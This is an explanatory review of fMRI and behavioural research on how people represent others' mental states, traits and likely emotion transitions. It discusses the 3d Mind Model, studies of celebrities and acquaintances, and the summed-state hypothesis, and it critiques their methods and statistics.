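More data does not explain the rise by itself. Pooling more than 113 participants reduces noise, which would increase a raw correlation with the group average. But the 47% was already corrected for noise, so adding participants should make the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. The first figure came from a single experiment, so it could still have been too low by chance.

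The figures are also shares of different totals, which probably matters more. Within one experiment, everything that recurs when the measurements are repeated counts as reliable, including the effects of its particular scenarios and task, while across several experiments only what they have in common does.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that, out of 100 units of reliable variation in one experiment, 47 come from the three dimensions, 12 from other dimensions that recur in every experiment, and 41 from scenarios and task details specific to this one. The three dimensions then explain 47% of the reliable variation within the experiment. Across experiments, the 41 specific units drop out, so the same three dimensions explain 47 of the remaining 59 units, or about 80%, even though neither the theory nor the brain has changed.

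The actual proportions are unknown. The model may also have improved, because the 58 candidates may have included better measures of the same three qualities than the original ratings. The second correction, for RSA's understatement, also complicates the comparison, because Thornton mentions it only in connection with the 47%. If the 80% does not include this correction, it should be compared with a figure closer to the 22% in the example above than to 47%, and the rise is even larger.

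Thornton reasonably interprets the 80% as describing people's "shared concepts of mental states". It is less informative about how the brain represents a state in a particular situation, where the circumstances also affect the neural pattern.

The 3d Mind Model also leaves out what a state is about. It gives planning the same coordinates whether someone is planning a birthday party or a burglary, and anger the same coordinates whether it is directed at a friend or a parking fine. Adding more dimensions of the same kind would not fully solve this, because what someone wants or believes can be almost any proposition, and "Anna wants Ben to leave" differs from "Ben wants Anna to leave" only in who wants whom to leave. To predict what Anna will do next, an observer needs to know what her state is about as well as what kind of state it is.

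### Similarity judgements, word use and other cultures

Thornton and Tamir also tested the model on data other than brain scans. In one test, volunteers on a research website judged how similar mental states were to one another. Each of the three dimensions predicted these judgements.

The other test used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from a large body of text so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers used fastText, a publicly available set of embeddings, and found that states close together on rationality, social impact and valence also tended to have similar embeddings. Each of the three dimensions helped predict this similarity.

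Brain activity, judgements and text all agree, so the three dimensions are unlikely to come from fMRI or its analysis. But the three kinds of evidence are not fully independent, because all of them depend on words for mental states. Volunteers in the 2015 experiment read the name of a state in every trial, and volunteers on the website compared states by name. The dimensions could therefore come from the meanings of the words, as may the five factors that Peabody and Goldberg found in judgements about trait words. The experiments with images make this less likely, but people looking at an image of an angry person may still think of the word "anger".

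Most of the early evidence also came from English speakers in the United States, and other cultures might divide up mental states differently. Thornton, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *The 3d Mind Model Characterizes How People Understand Mental States*, used word embeddings to investigate this. They built the embeddings from three sources:

- 163 million English-language tweets from 57 countries
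- billions of words from web pages in 17 languages
- curated texts from four historical societies, covering more than 2,000 years

In every country, language and society studied, the 3d Mind Model significantly predicted how similar the words for different mental states were in meaning.

The three sources are not equally informative. The tweets come from many countries but are all in English, and people who tweet in English may be more alike across countries than their compatriots are. The web pages are a better test because each language has its own vocabulary for states. However, modern languages borrow heavily from one another, and many pages are translations. The historical texts are free of the internet's influence, but most people in past societies could not write, so the surviving texts reflect a small, mostly educated group.

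A significant fit everywhere shows that the dimensions are widely shared, but not that they are equally important everywhere or that no others matter. A society that cares a lot about whether a mental state is loyal or pious could have another dimension for that quality, and the three dimensions would still predict similarity well above chance.

The study also measured language use, not brain activity. Its results support the idea that many cultures talk about mental states in similar ways, as one would expect if their members' brains also represent the states along similar dimensions. But the results would look much the same if brains differed and the similarities came from common features of human life, such as people everywhere writing about grief in connection with death and fear in connection with danger. Deciding between these explanations would take fMRI experiments with speakers of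 several languages, using scenarios that people in each place find natural.

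## Known people: warmth, competence, power and sociality

Researchers can study the idea of grief with a single word, because the idea is much the same whoever feels it. An impression of a person, however, depends on what the observer has seen, heard or read about them. Some researchers therefore teach volunteers about invented people, whose traits they can set in advance. Others ask about friends or celebrities, whom volunteers know far more about but whose traits researchers can only measure.

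### Four invented characters

Hassabis, Spreng and colleagues (2013), in *Imagine All the People*, invented four characters who differed on two of the Big Five dimensions, agreeableness and extraversion. There was one character for each combination of high and low on the two traits. Volunteers got to know the characters from photographs, names and short statements, according to OnFiction's *Mental models* (2015). In the scanner they read about situations, such as spilling a drink in a bar, and imagined how one of the characters would behave.

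Patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex distinguished the four characters from one another. Patterns in the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, distinguished high from low agreeableness, and patterns in the posterior cingulate cortex, next to the precuneus, distinguished high from low extraversion. Activity in the regions that distinguished traits also tended to rise and fall with activity in the regions that distinguished characters. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the brain codes traits in separate regions, combines them into a "personality model" of each person, and uses it to predict what that person will do.

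*The medial prefrontal cortex in constructing personality models*, a commentary by Freeman and Stolier (2014), gives the two trait regions the other way round. This discrepancy matters little for their main doubt, which is about what the patterns represent. Imagining a disagreeable man who has just spilled his drink may annoy a volunteer, and imagining an introvert may evoke a quieter mood. A classifier could pick up the annoyance or the mood and appear to detect the trait. Freeman and Stolier think the involvement of different regions for the two traits supports this doubt, because earlier repetition suppression experiments, such as those by Ma and colleagues, had led them to expect a single region that codes many traits.

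The design also leaves open what the medial prefrontal cortex distinguishes. Each character was the only one with that combination of traits, so a region that stored four faces or four names would separate the characters just as well as a region that combined agreeableness with extraversion. With two characters for each combination, researchers could train a classifier on one set of four and test whether it recognised the same combinations in the other set. Freeman and Stolier recommend using all five personality dimensions, with several levels of each. They also raise the possibility that the brain has no unified model of a person and instead retrieves whatever facts about someone the situation calls for.

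A later experiment used sitcom characters, who are richer than people described by a list of statements. In *Activation of Person Knowledge in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, volunteers became familiar with one sitcom, then watched new scenes from it and from a sitcom they had not studied. Knowing the characters made activity patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex more similar during the new scenes. All the scenes took place in unfamiliar locations, so memories of the usual sets cannot explain the effect. This supports the region's role in knowledge about individuals, but the experiment did not test whether that knowledge is organized along dimensions.

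### Twenty acquaintances in six settings

Thornton and Mitchell (2017), in *Consistent Neural Activity Patterns Represent Personally Familiar People*, asked volunteers to imagine 20 people they knew personally, such as friends, relatives and co-workers, in each of six settings: a beach, a grocery shop, a fair, a doctor's waiting room, a restaurant and a long car journey. The settings were ordinary enough to suit almost anyone but very different from one another.

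The researchers looked for brain regions where the activity pattern for a person stayed similar across settings, such as a friend at the beach and in a doctor's waiting room. Because the settings differed, they could not explain the similarity. The researchers found such regions in the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, the medial parietal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. They then looked for regions where the pattern for a setting stayed similar whoever was there. The two sets of regions overlapped only in the medial parietal cortex, which suggests that most of the regions that represent a person do not also represent where that person is.

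According to the abstract of Thornton's dissertation, *The Neural Organization of Social Knowledge* (2017), both broad and fine detail in brain activity patterns distinguished the people whom volunteers thought about. When a volunteer thinks about their sister, activity should therefore differ between large brain areas and between neighbouring voxels.

It was much less clear whether these patterns followed trait dimensions. Thornton and Mitchell used RSA to test several established theories, including warmth and competence, and found tentative support at best. Volunteers' own judgements of how similar their acquaintances were did predict which ones evoked similar patterns, as did their ratings of how vividly and accurately they had imagined each person.

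The similarity judgements suggest that the patterns have some psychological structure, even though the theories did not clearly capture it. Vividness is harder to interpret. People can probably picture a partner more vividly than a colleague from another office, so vividness may reflect how well they know someone. If so, two close friends could evoke similar patterns even if one were warm and the other cold.

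### Sixty public figures

Because of these ambiguous results, Thornton and Mitchell designed the 2018 celebrity experiment to compare theories as well as find evidence for them. Thornton explains the practical advantage of using famous people in *Celebrities on the Brain*. Volunteers know a good deal about them, as they do about their friends, but every volunteer can also think about the same 60 people. The researchers could therefore check whether a given celebrity evoked similar patterns in different brains.

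The study's 60 people were chosen through surveys and a text analysis of Wikipedia biographies to be widely known but otherwise as different as possible. They included Amelia Earhart, Bruce Lee and George W. Bush. Only 10 were women, which Thornton attributes to the biased perceptions of the people surveyed.

The researchers tested four theories of how people perceive others: the stereotype content model (warmth and competence), mind perception theory (agency and experience), face perception theory (trustworthiness and dominance) and the Big Five. These theories cover 11 traits, to which Thornton and Mitchell added intelligence and attractiveness. Kim and colleagues report that 869 people rated the celebrities online, each scoring all 60 on a single trait, which gives about 67 raters per trait.

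The researchers added a synthetic model made up of the three dimensions that PCA found in these ratings, which they called power, valence and sociality. A feared dictator would presumably score high on power and low on valence, and a reclusive but well-loved novelist high on valence and low on sociality. These examples are illustrations, not published scores. In this model, warmth and competence are mixtures of the new dimensions. Warmth is probably close to valence, and competence probably overlaps partly with power.

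For each theory, Thornton and Mitchell fitted an encoding model and used it to reconstruct the neural pattern for each celebrity. All four models were well above chance and about equally accurate. The synthetic model was more accurate than any of them.

The four theories performed about equally well, even though one has only two dimensions, warmth and competence, and the Big Five has five. This is probably because the theories overlap, capturing much of the same variation under different names. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer warmth and competence to, say, trustworthiness and dominance as a description of what the brain represents.

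The synthetic model's advantage is modest evidence for power, valence and sociality in particular. The model drew on ratings of all 13 traits, while each theory used only its own two or five, and Thornton calls the advantage unsurprising for that reason. Other ways of combining the 13 traits might have done as well. The advantage did not come from having more dimensions, since the synthetic model has three and the Big Five has five, or from fitting the brain data, since the PCA used only the online ratings.

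The synthetic model reached about two-thirds of the noise ceiling. Thornton takes this to mean that social psychology is "well more than half way towards a complete description" of how people map one another, though he adds that the figure is probably something of an overestimate. If accuracy is a correlation, the model explains about 44% of the reliable variance, which is the square of two-thirds.

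The encoding models could also predict brain activity for famous people and volunteers whose data had not been used to fit them. For example, a model fitted without any data on Justin Bieber could predict the pattern he evoked. Predictions for new volunteers were better than chance but far from precise.

The dimensions might predict activity patterns for new celebrities and volunteers only because they correlate with other properties. Thornton found that activity in some regions increases with how famous a person is, and the most powerful people in a list like this one may also be the most famous. A model based on fame might therefore predict new patterns too.

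As a joke, Thornton tested whether the brain arranges celebrities by their Bacon number, the number of films it takes to link someone to the actor Kevin Bacon. For the 48 celebrities who had a Bacon number, it correlated with pattern similarity at 0.18. Shuffling the numbers gave a correlation at least that strong 23% of the time, so the result was not significant. An analysis with one comparison per celebrity, instead of 1,770 pairs, can produce a correlation this large by chance.

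### From people to mental states

Thornton and Mitchell then used the encoding models they had trained on celebrities to predict activity patterns in a separate experiment on mental states, such as happiness, anger and planning. Two models, the stereotype content model and the synthetic model, succeeded. Thornton and Mitchell concluded that the brain uses a partly shared code for traits and states.

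This is a demanding test because a model that had learned about people could not have learned anything specific to the word "anger" or to the scenarios that accompanied it. Both experiments involved reading and pressing buttons, but activity common to all trials would not help the model tell one state from another. Thornton interprets the result to mean that thinking about a habitually positive person evokes a pattern similar to the one for a positive state, such as relaxation. Thornton and colleagues later built on this link by proposing that people represent others as the states those others habitually experience.

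Valence could explain most of the transfer between people and states, since it is the only dimension named in both the synthetic model of people and the 3d Mind Model of states. If an encoding model with valence alone predicted the states equally well, the shared code might be little more than a distinction between good and bad. Freeman and Stolier's concern about invented characters also applies, because volunteers may like some celebrities and dislike others, and may find relaxation more pleasant to think about than anger. The patterns in both experiments would then reflect the volunteers' own reactions, and the transfer would be weak evidence about how the brain represents other minds.

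fMRI is too coarse to show how neurons might code such a dimension. The conference abstracts of SANS (2025), the Social and Affective Neuroscience Society, include a talk by Salman Qasim on neurons in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain. He found grid-like activity in the entorhinal cortex and the amygdala as emotions varied in valence and arousal. Grid cells are best known from navigation, where each one fires at regularly spaced points as an animal moves through a room. A similar arrangement for emotions would mean that some neurons treat valence and arousal as the two directions of a map. The finding concerns emotions, so it does not show that the brain places people on such a map, and a conference abstract is only preliminary evidence.

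### Why friends and celebrities gave different results

Trait theories predicted brain activity patterns for celebrities well above chance, but had only tentative support when volunteers imagined their acquaintances. This is probably because people think about the two groups differently. Someone may think of a politician as powerful and cold, but know a sister mostly through shared experiences that a few ratings cannot capture. Earlier fMRI studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that different brain regions respond to famous, personally familiar and unfamiliar people.

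Thornton accepts that this may play a part, but thinks much of the difference comes from the methods. The celebrity experiment collected more data, both from each volunteer and across volunteers, and compared 1,770 pairs of people instead of 190.

The ratings were also more reliable. Online raters can score celebrities such as Bruce Lee but not a volunteer's relatives, so the researchers could average many ratings for each celebrity. If a single person's rating has a reliability of 0.2, the average of 67 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.94 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If the true correlation between a trait and some neural measure were 0.30, a single rater's scores would correlate with that measure at only about 0.13, and the averaged scores at about 0.29. An experiment with single raters could therefore miss a dimension that the brain uses.

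The task also changed, from imagining acquaintances in open-ended scenes to judging how well specific statements fitted celebrities. Volunteers have to use what they know of Bill Nye's character to decide whether he would like to learn karate, but they can imagine a friend at the beach without doing so. The analysis changed too, from RSA to encoding models. With so many differences, comparing the two experiments cannot show how much each change contributed.

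More recent work makes it less likely that familiarity alone is the reason. Chavez, Guthrie and Kapustka (2025), in *Person Knowledge Is Independently Encoded by Allocentric and Egocentric Reference Frames*, scanned 108 people from 20 groups whose members knew one another. According to Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists uncover a fascinating fact about social thinking in the brain*, these were groups of six, such as student clubs, co-workers or friends. Everyone rated themselves and the other members on traits related to warmth and competence. In the scanner, they saw a member's name with a word such as "happy" or "clumsy" and decided whether the word applied.

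Members whom a participant had rated as similar tended to evoke similar activity patterns in several regions, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex) and the posterior cingulate cortex. Similarity to the participant was associated with patterns in different regions. So ratings of warmth and competence can predict patterns for people the participants know personally, at least when the task asks about traits.

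Some of the similarity between two members' patterns may also come from giving the same answers in the task, because a participant will answer many of the words the same way for members they consider similar. Each participant thought about only five other members, which gives ten pairs, so the evidence depends on combining many participants. The ratings covered only warmth and competence, so the experiment could not show whether power and sociality would have predicted the patterns better.

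Chavez and colleagues also found that each participant's own ratings matched the brain data better than the group's average ratings did. This complicates the argument about reliability, because averaging removes noise but also removes whatever is particular to one person's view. People's views of a mutual friend may differ for good reasons. For celebrities, whom most people know from the same films and news reports, the loss may be small. For acquaintances, a researcher would do better to ask each participant for the same ratings several times than to average across participants.

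Different people's brains respond in similar ways to someone they all know, though. Researchers trained classifiers on some participants' brain activity and used them to identify which face another participant was looking at (Dartmouth, *How Shared Neural Codes Help Us Recognize Familiar Faces*, 2021). When participants had only seen the faces before, this worked only in regions that process faces visually. When they knew the people personally, it also worked in the dorsal (upper) medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus. The similarity could come from shared impressions of the person's traits or from knowing the same facts about them, such as their job.

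To settle the question, an experiment would need the same task, the same number of trials and equally reliable ratings for famous people and acquaintances. Without such an experiment, the weaker result for acquaintances is poor evidence that people represent their friends without trait dimensions.

### Trait concepts and the contribution of language

Researchers can also study the traits themselves, without choosing the people who have them. In *Brain-wide representation of social knowledge*, Alcalá-López and colleagues (2024) scanned 30 participants while they listened to definitions of 36 traits, such as "She says what she really thinks, without lying or pretending" for "sincere". After each definition, participants had two seconds to imagine a relative, acquaintance or famous character of their choice behaving that way.

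Half of the 36 traits were socially desirable and half were undesirable. In each half, nine traits had definitions that mentioned emotions, such as "grateful" or "envious", and nine did not, such as "clever" or "lazy". Because the researchers chose traits to vary in desirability and affect (whether a trait involves emotion), the experiment could show that the brain distinguishes traits along these dimensions, but not that they are the main dimensions.

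Classifiers could tell desirable from undesirable traits, and emotional from unemotional ones, in many brain regions, including the precuneus, the cingulate cortex, the temporal lobes and the medial prefrontal cortex. They also succeeded with pairs of traits left out of training, so they had not just learned to recognise individual definitions. They classified desirability more accurately than emotionality in many regions, and no region showed the opposite.

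The researchers see this as a sign that desirability matters more in knowledge about people. A simpler possible explanation is that the traits differed more in desirability than in affect. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the desirable traits at 84 for desirability and the undesirable ones at 15, a gap of 69 points. For affect, the two halves scored 69 and 46, a gap of 23. Participants' affect ratings were also much less consistent from before the scan to after it. A classifier should be less able to separate groups that participants rated more similarly, whichever dimension matters more in the brain.

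To test the contribution of language, Alcalá-López and colleagues fed the definitions to a Spanish version of the language model GPT-2. They took the activations from its eighth layer, with 768 numbers for each of up to 21 tokens (words or pieces of words). Using RSA, they found that definitions with similar activations also evoked similar brain patterns in the upper and front parts of the temporal lobes on both sides, including areas that process sound and speech. They found no such match in the medial prefrontal and medial parietal regions where the classifiers had worked.

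GPT-2's activations also carried some information about the two dimensions. A classifier using them scored 0.74 for affect and 0.62 for desirability, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The order was reversed in the brain. If the brain patterns came only from the wording of the definitions, one might expect the same order in both, so the difference is weak evidence that participants' brains added something beyond the wording when they imagined a person.

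Wording could still explain part of the result for desirability. In the English translations, more than half of the undesirable traits are defined with a negative word such as "not", "never" or "without", compared with two of the 18 desirable ones. The researchers matched the groups on word frequency and controlled sentence length, but neither step removes this difference. A region that responds to negation would help a classifier separate greedy people from generous ones, even if the region carried no information about greed. Defining each trait both with and without negative words would show how much of the effect comes from negation.

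## How person representations may be built from states and used for prediction

Thornton and Mitchell's encoding models, trained on celebrities, could predict activity patterns for mental states, so the brain probably uses a partly shared code for people and mental states. Thornton and colleagues proposed that the codes overlap because the brain represents a person as a combination of the states the person habitually experiences, which they call the summed-state hypothesis. For example, the pattern for a cheerful friend who worries a lot would be mostly the pattern for joy, with a good deal of the pattern for worry.

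An observer can often read a state from someone's voice, face or circumstances. Inferring a trait is harder, because the observer must work out how much of the person's behaviour came from the situations they were in. States also help predict what someone will do in the moment, since angry people tend to fight and tired people tend to rest, whereas a trait stays the same from one hour to the next.

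Earlier research on faces suggested a similar idea. Very trustworthy-looking faces seem to be smiling slightly even when neutral, so first impressions may partly be guesses about a person's usual mood.

### The sum

The hypothesis can be written as a weighted sum:

pattern for a person = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

Each S is the activity pattern for one state, and each w is a weight based on how often people think the person is in that state. The weights for one person add up to 1.

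Suppose there are only two states and three voxels. Joy evokes the pattern (6, 2, 1) and anger evokes (2, 6, 1). Rosa is mostly joyful, with weights of 0.75 for joy and 0.25 for anger, so her reconstructed pattern is (5, 3, 1). Tom has the opposite weights, so his is (3, 5, 1). If a scanner records the pattern (5, 2, 2) when someone thinks about Rosa, that pattern correlates at 0.87 with her reconstruction and at 0 with Tom's. The difference between these matched and unmatched correlations measures how specific the reconstruction is to Rosa.

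The difference is smaller when people are more alike. If the weights were 0.55 and 0.45 instead, the same recorded pattern would correlate at 0.60 with Rosa's reconstruction and at 0.40 with Tom's.

### Rebuilding 60 famous people

Thornton and colleagues took the state patterns from two earlier experiments with different volunteers and averaged each state's pattern across the volunteers in each experiment. In the experiment with 60 states, such as embarrassment, 20 volunteers chose between scenarios. In the other, 28 volunteers rated how much a single scenario would evoke one of 15 states.

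More than 1,300 online raters judged how often each of the 60 famous people experienced the states. The researchers divided the ratings for each state by their total across people, so that states everyone experiences often would not dominate. They then scaled each person's weights to add up to 1. Bill Nye's weights included 0.086 for patience, 0.077 for embarrassment and 0.07 for being in a trance. These weights probably come from the 15-state experiment, in which equal weights would be about 0.067. If so, Nye's mixture was not very different from an even one.

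The researchers compared the reconstructions with the patterns of the 29 volunteers who had thought about the celebrities. Matched correlations were higher than unmatched ones by an average of 0.021 for reconstructions from the 60 states and 0.036 for those from the 15 states.

These differences were very small but consistent across volunteers. Their standardized sizes (Cohen's d, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across volunteers) were 0.81 in the 60-state test and 1.18 in the 15-state test. If the differences follow a bell curve, about four in five volunteers would show a positive difference in the first test and nearly nine in ten in the second.

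Small raw differences are unsurprising because a single volunteer's pattern for a celebrity is noisy, the state patterns came from other people's brains, and the celebrities' weights may all have been fairly similar. The test shows that the state patterns contain some information about specific people. Without a noise ceiling for this comparison, it doesn't show how much of a person's pattern consists of states.

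### Summed states compared with traits

Thornton and colleagues also tested whether states or traits better explain which famous people seem alike. For states, they correlated the ratings of each pair of people across all 60 states. For traits, they used the distance between each pair on power, valence and sociality, the three dimensions that had outperformed the older trait theories.

The researchers compared these predictions with five measures of similarity: neural patterns, direct ratings of how similar two people are, the overlap between the words in their Wikipedia biographies, and volunteers' choices and reaction times in an online task. In that task, volunteers chose which of two celebrities was more like a third.

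| Measure | States | Traits | States, controlling for traits | Traits, controlling for states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural patterns (correlation) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Similarity ratings (correlation) | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Biographies (correlation) | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Choices (odds) | 2.56 | 2.39 | 1.93 | 1.63 |
| Reaction times (standardized coefficient) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

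States did better than traits on every measure. Once the researchers controlled for states, traits added nothing significant for biographies or reaction times, though they added something for the other three measures. The summed-state predictions matched volunteers' choices on 67% of trials, where chance was 50%.

The advantage remained when the researchers used all 13 trait ratings instead of the three dimensions, and they report that the number of states and traits does not explain it either. But the two predictions differed in method as well as content, because one used correlations and the other used distances.

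The gap was largest for biographies, and occupation may explain part of it. Raters might assume that athletes are often exhausted and scientists often curious, and a biography's vocabulary depends heavily on its subject's job. If so, the state ratings would predict the text well partly because they reflect people's jobs.

The estimate that summed states explain 70.2% of the reliable neural variance comes from comparing the frequency ratings with the similarities between the celebrities' neural patterns, not from the reconstructions. It is therefore evidence that people with similar emotional lives evoke similar patterns, but not direct evidence that the brain builds those patterns by adding states together.

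### Whether the data can separate states from traits

A reconstruction could also succeed if the brain doesn't represent a person by adding up states. If the brain represented both people and states only by valence, with joy at +1 and anger at −1, Rosa's weights would put her reconstruction at +0.5 and Tom's at −0.5. Each would match the right person better because Rosa seems more pleasant than Tom. Any shared dimension that the brain encodes in proportion to its strength would give the same result. The reconstructions are therefore strong evidence that the brain uses a shared code for people and states, which the transfer from celebrities to states had already suggested, but weaker evidence that it adds up states to represent people.

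Valence can't be the whole explanation, because state ratings still predicted neural similarity after the researchers controlled for power, valence and sociality. But the state ratings may just reflect other traits. Raters don't observe celebrities' moods through the day, and someone who thinks Bill Nye is curious will probably say that he is often curious. The sixty frequency ratings could then work as a detailed trait questionnaire. Thornton and colleagues acknowledge that people probably know more about celebrities' traits than their states, though they think this makes the test harder for their hypothesis.

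Some evidence suggests that the states were not just relabeled traits. Even brief states that seem least like traits, such as ecstasy, helped to reconstruct the neural patterns that represent people, although more lasting and trait-like states helped more. Some traits, such as trustworthiness, have no corresponding state.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a trait is any lasting feature of a person, then being often worried is itself a trait, and the study compared two kinds of trait. Thornton and colleagues accept this reading and suggest that people may still use ordinary trait words because they are easier to communicate. Calling a friend cheerful, for example, is quicker than listing the percentage of time she spends in each mood.

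A better test would separate the two kinds of information in advance. Over many short scenes, volunteers could learn about invented characters who have the same trait descriptions but differ in their moods. If the characters' neural patterns then differed as the sums predict, trait impressions would be a less likely explanation. Testing friends and relatives would also help, because the 2019 study used only public figures.

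### Situations and states as sums of actions

If the brain represents people as sums of their mental states, it might also build its representations of those states from something simpler. In *Neural representations of situations and mental states*, Thornton and Tamir (2024) tested whether the brain builds its representations of states and situations from the actions that go with them. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction.

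Twenty-eight volunteers considered pairs drawn from 60 situations, 60 mental states and 60 actions, and judged how likely the two items were to go together. For example, someone in an elevator is very likely to be waiting and very unlikely to be bathing. In a separate online study, 900 people rated the same kinds of pairs, and the researchers used these ratings as weights when combining neural patterns. To reconstruct the pattern for being at a funeral, they added up the action patterns, giving a low weight to dancing. The action patterns came from trials that did not involve situations, so they shared no trials with the situation patterns.

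| Reconstruction | Matched minus unmatched | Cohen's d | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations from actions | 0.0017 | 0.49 | 0.043 |
| Mental states from actions | 0.0016 | 0.50 | 0.039 |
| Situations from mental states | 0.00016 | 0.078 | 0.97 |

Two of the three predictions succeeded, but only narrowly. The third was that mental states would sum to situations, because some states suit some situations better than others, as glee suits a party better than a funeral. This prediction failed, and the difference was only about a tenth the size of the others. In exploratory analyses, situations and states did evoke more similar patterns when people thought they went together. The two are therefore probably related in the brain, but not through this kind of sum.

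The successful differences were 12 to 23 times smaller than those in the 2019 study. The methods probably explain some of this, since the earlier study averaged state patterns across volunteers and smoothed the images, while this one used unsmoothed patterns within each volunteer's brain. Thornton and Tamir describe the reconstructions as far from perfect and conclude that other factors must also contribute.

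They also checked whether a single likely action, such as crying at a funeral, could explain the results. Weighted sums reconstructed the patterns more accurately than the most likely action alone, and about 40% of the actions contributed to the best reconstruction of each state. The most likely actions received more weight than their ratings implied, and the least likely received negative weights. The brain may therefore represent calmness partly through the actions calm people are unlikely to take.

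The study departed from its plan in some details. The pandemic stopped data collection before the researchers reached their target of 34 volunteers, and they relaxed the exclusion rules to keep as much data as possible. They also had to change the regression that estimates activity patterns, because every trial involved two items and the planned version could not separate them. None of these changes is suspicious, but the p-values are so close to 0.05 that a replication would be valuable.

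Thornton and Tamir combine the two studies into a hierarchy in which the brain builds states from actions and people from states. But in their exploratory analysis, sums of mental states also reconstructed actions, with a difference of 0.0018. If the sums work in both directions, they can't show which representations the brain builds from which. Actions and states may instead share dimensions such as valence, so that each can be used to approximate the other.

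### Predicting the next emotion

A representation of someone's state is more useful if it helps predict what they will feel next. A transition probability is the probability of moving from one state to another. If 60 of 100 reports of excitement are followed by reports of happiness, the transition probability from excited to happy is 0.6.

Thornton and Tamir (2017), in *Mental models accurately predict emotion transitions*, tested whether people know how likely one emotion is to follow another. They used existing datasets in which people had reported their feelings repeatedly, mostly when a phone or app prompted them during the day. One dataset contained 2 million reports. The researchers calculated how often each emotion followed each of the others, and asked online raters to estimate the same probabilities for another person.

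The raters' estimates correlated with the actual transitions in all five datasets. Thornton explains in *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* that the raters knew only the current emotion, not who the person was, what situation they were in or what had just happened to them.

Raters relied on all four dimensions that PCA had produced from earlier ratings of mental states, but only valence, social impact and rationality each clearly made their predictions more accurate. The fourth dimension, human mind, had also failed to predict neural similarity. Similarity between emotions did not fully explain the raters' accuracy, so the result is less likely to depend only on near-synonyms, as it might if someone who reports guilt chooses the word "ashamed" the next time.

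Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues (2021), in *How far in the future can we predict others' affective states?*, asked 62 people to rate transitions between 37 emotions at intervals from 15 minutes to four days. The ratings tended to become more uncertain as the interval grew. This makes sense because a person's mood in four days depends more on what happens in the meantime than on their mood now.

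People can make similar predictions about behaviour. *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions* (Thornton and Tamir, 2021) compared participants' ratings of how likely one action is to follow another with the transitions in four large naturalistic datasets. Across five preregistered studies, participants knew which actions tend to follow others.

Transitions also connect prediction to the summed-state hypothesis, because they determine how often someone is in each state. Suppose that each hour, Rosa becomes sad with probability 0.1 if she is happy, and happy with probability 0.3 if she is sad. In the long run she will be happy 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of the time. An observer who knew her transitions could therefore work out the weights for her sum. The weights alone wouldn't be enough to recover her transitions, because someone whose moods change ten times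 more slowly could also be happy 75% of the time.

### Likely next states in the scanner

*The social brain automatically predicts others' future mental states* (2019) reports an fMRI test of whether the brain starts to represent a likely next state while someone is thinking about the current one. The test used data from the 15-state experiment that had supplied patterns for the reconstructions. Volunteers only judged how much scenarios evoked each state and were not asked to predict what would follow.

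States that people thought were likely to follow one another evoked more similar activity patterns, particularly in the medial prefrontal cortex. For example, the pattern for awe should be closer to the pattern for joy than to the pattern for rage. Trial order is unlikely to have caused this similarity, because each state came immediately before every state, including itself, once per scanning run. Likely transitions were therefore no more common than unlikely ones, and noise that carries over between neighbouring trials should not have made the patterns for likely transitions more similar.

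Similarity between states is a more serious alternative explanation. Awe and joy are both pleasant, so their patterns might resemble each other even if the brain predicts nothing. The three dimensions of the 3d Mind Model explained much of the link between transitions and neural patterns. In *Seeing the Social Future*, Thornton treats this as part of the theory. He compares the dimensions to a map on which people usually travel to nearby places, so locating someone's current state also indicates which state is likely to come next.

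Distance on a map is the same in both directions, but the likelihood of moving from one mental state to another can depend on the direction. For example, people are much more likely to become tired after feeling energetic than the reverse. The researchers chose the 15 states to include large asymmetries like this and developed a version of RSA that could detect them. Asymmetries in the neural patterns correlated with asymmetries in the transition ratings, but not with the much smaller asymmetries in the similarity ratings. This is the study's best evidence that the patterns reflect something about the future as well as how similar two states are.

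The precuneus also responded more when the sequence of states was unpredictable. This fits the idea that the brain makes predictions and reacts when they are wrong, but Thornton cautions that the precuneus has so many functions that activity there is weak evidence for any particular one.

Learning experiments suggest that transitions can also change how people think about the states themselves. *Transition Dynamics Shape Mental State Concepts* reports nine behavioural experiments with 1,439 participants, in which people who saw frequent transitions between two states came to judge them as more alike. A map of states may therefore partly reflect which states tend to follow each other. If so, controlling for similarity also removes some of the effect of transitions, so similarity and transitions can't be fully separated as explanations.

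### From a person's mind to their states

Transition ratings usually concern an average person, but someone who is slow to forgive may stay angry long after most people have calmed down. In the Mind-space proposal, Conway and colleagues explain how observers take such differences into account, as when they expect a very suspicious Sally to look in Anne's box first. In symbols, an observer estimates

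P(state | situation, position in Mind-space)

the probability of a state given both. The dimensions can include memory and intelligence as well as personality. For example, most people who leave chocolate in a cupboard will later look for it there, but an observer who knows that Walter is very forgetful should be less sure that he will.

How much the position matters depends on how precise a prediction it allows. Suppose that an observer predicts someone's fear on a scale from 0 to 10. The person is being chased by a bear, which suggests a score of 9 with a variance of 1. They are also known to be brave, which suggests a score of 3, but with a variance of 9. Weighting each prediction by its precision (1 divided by the variance) gives

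(9 × 1 + 3 × 1/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 8.4

so the bear matters much more than the bravery. In a quiet waiting room, where the situation says little about how someone feels, their character would count for more.

Conway and colleagues designed the framework to explain why some people are better than others at understanding minds. An observer might misunderstand someone because they lack a relevant dimension, put the person in the wrong place on it, don't try to locate them, or have mistaken ideas about how people at that location think. Experience also matters, because it shapes the observer's idea of an average person. Someone who has lived among untrustworthy people may imagine the average person as more suspicious than others do, and so assume that a stranger is suspicious.

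Some evidence suggests that people's predictions differ in such ways. *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions* reports that lonelier participants expected other people to switch between positive and negative emotions more often, and were less confident in their predictions. The association does not show whether loneliness distorts the predictions or poor predictions contribute to loneliness.

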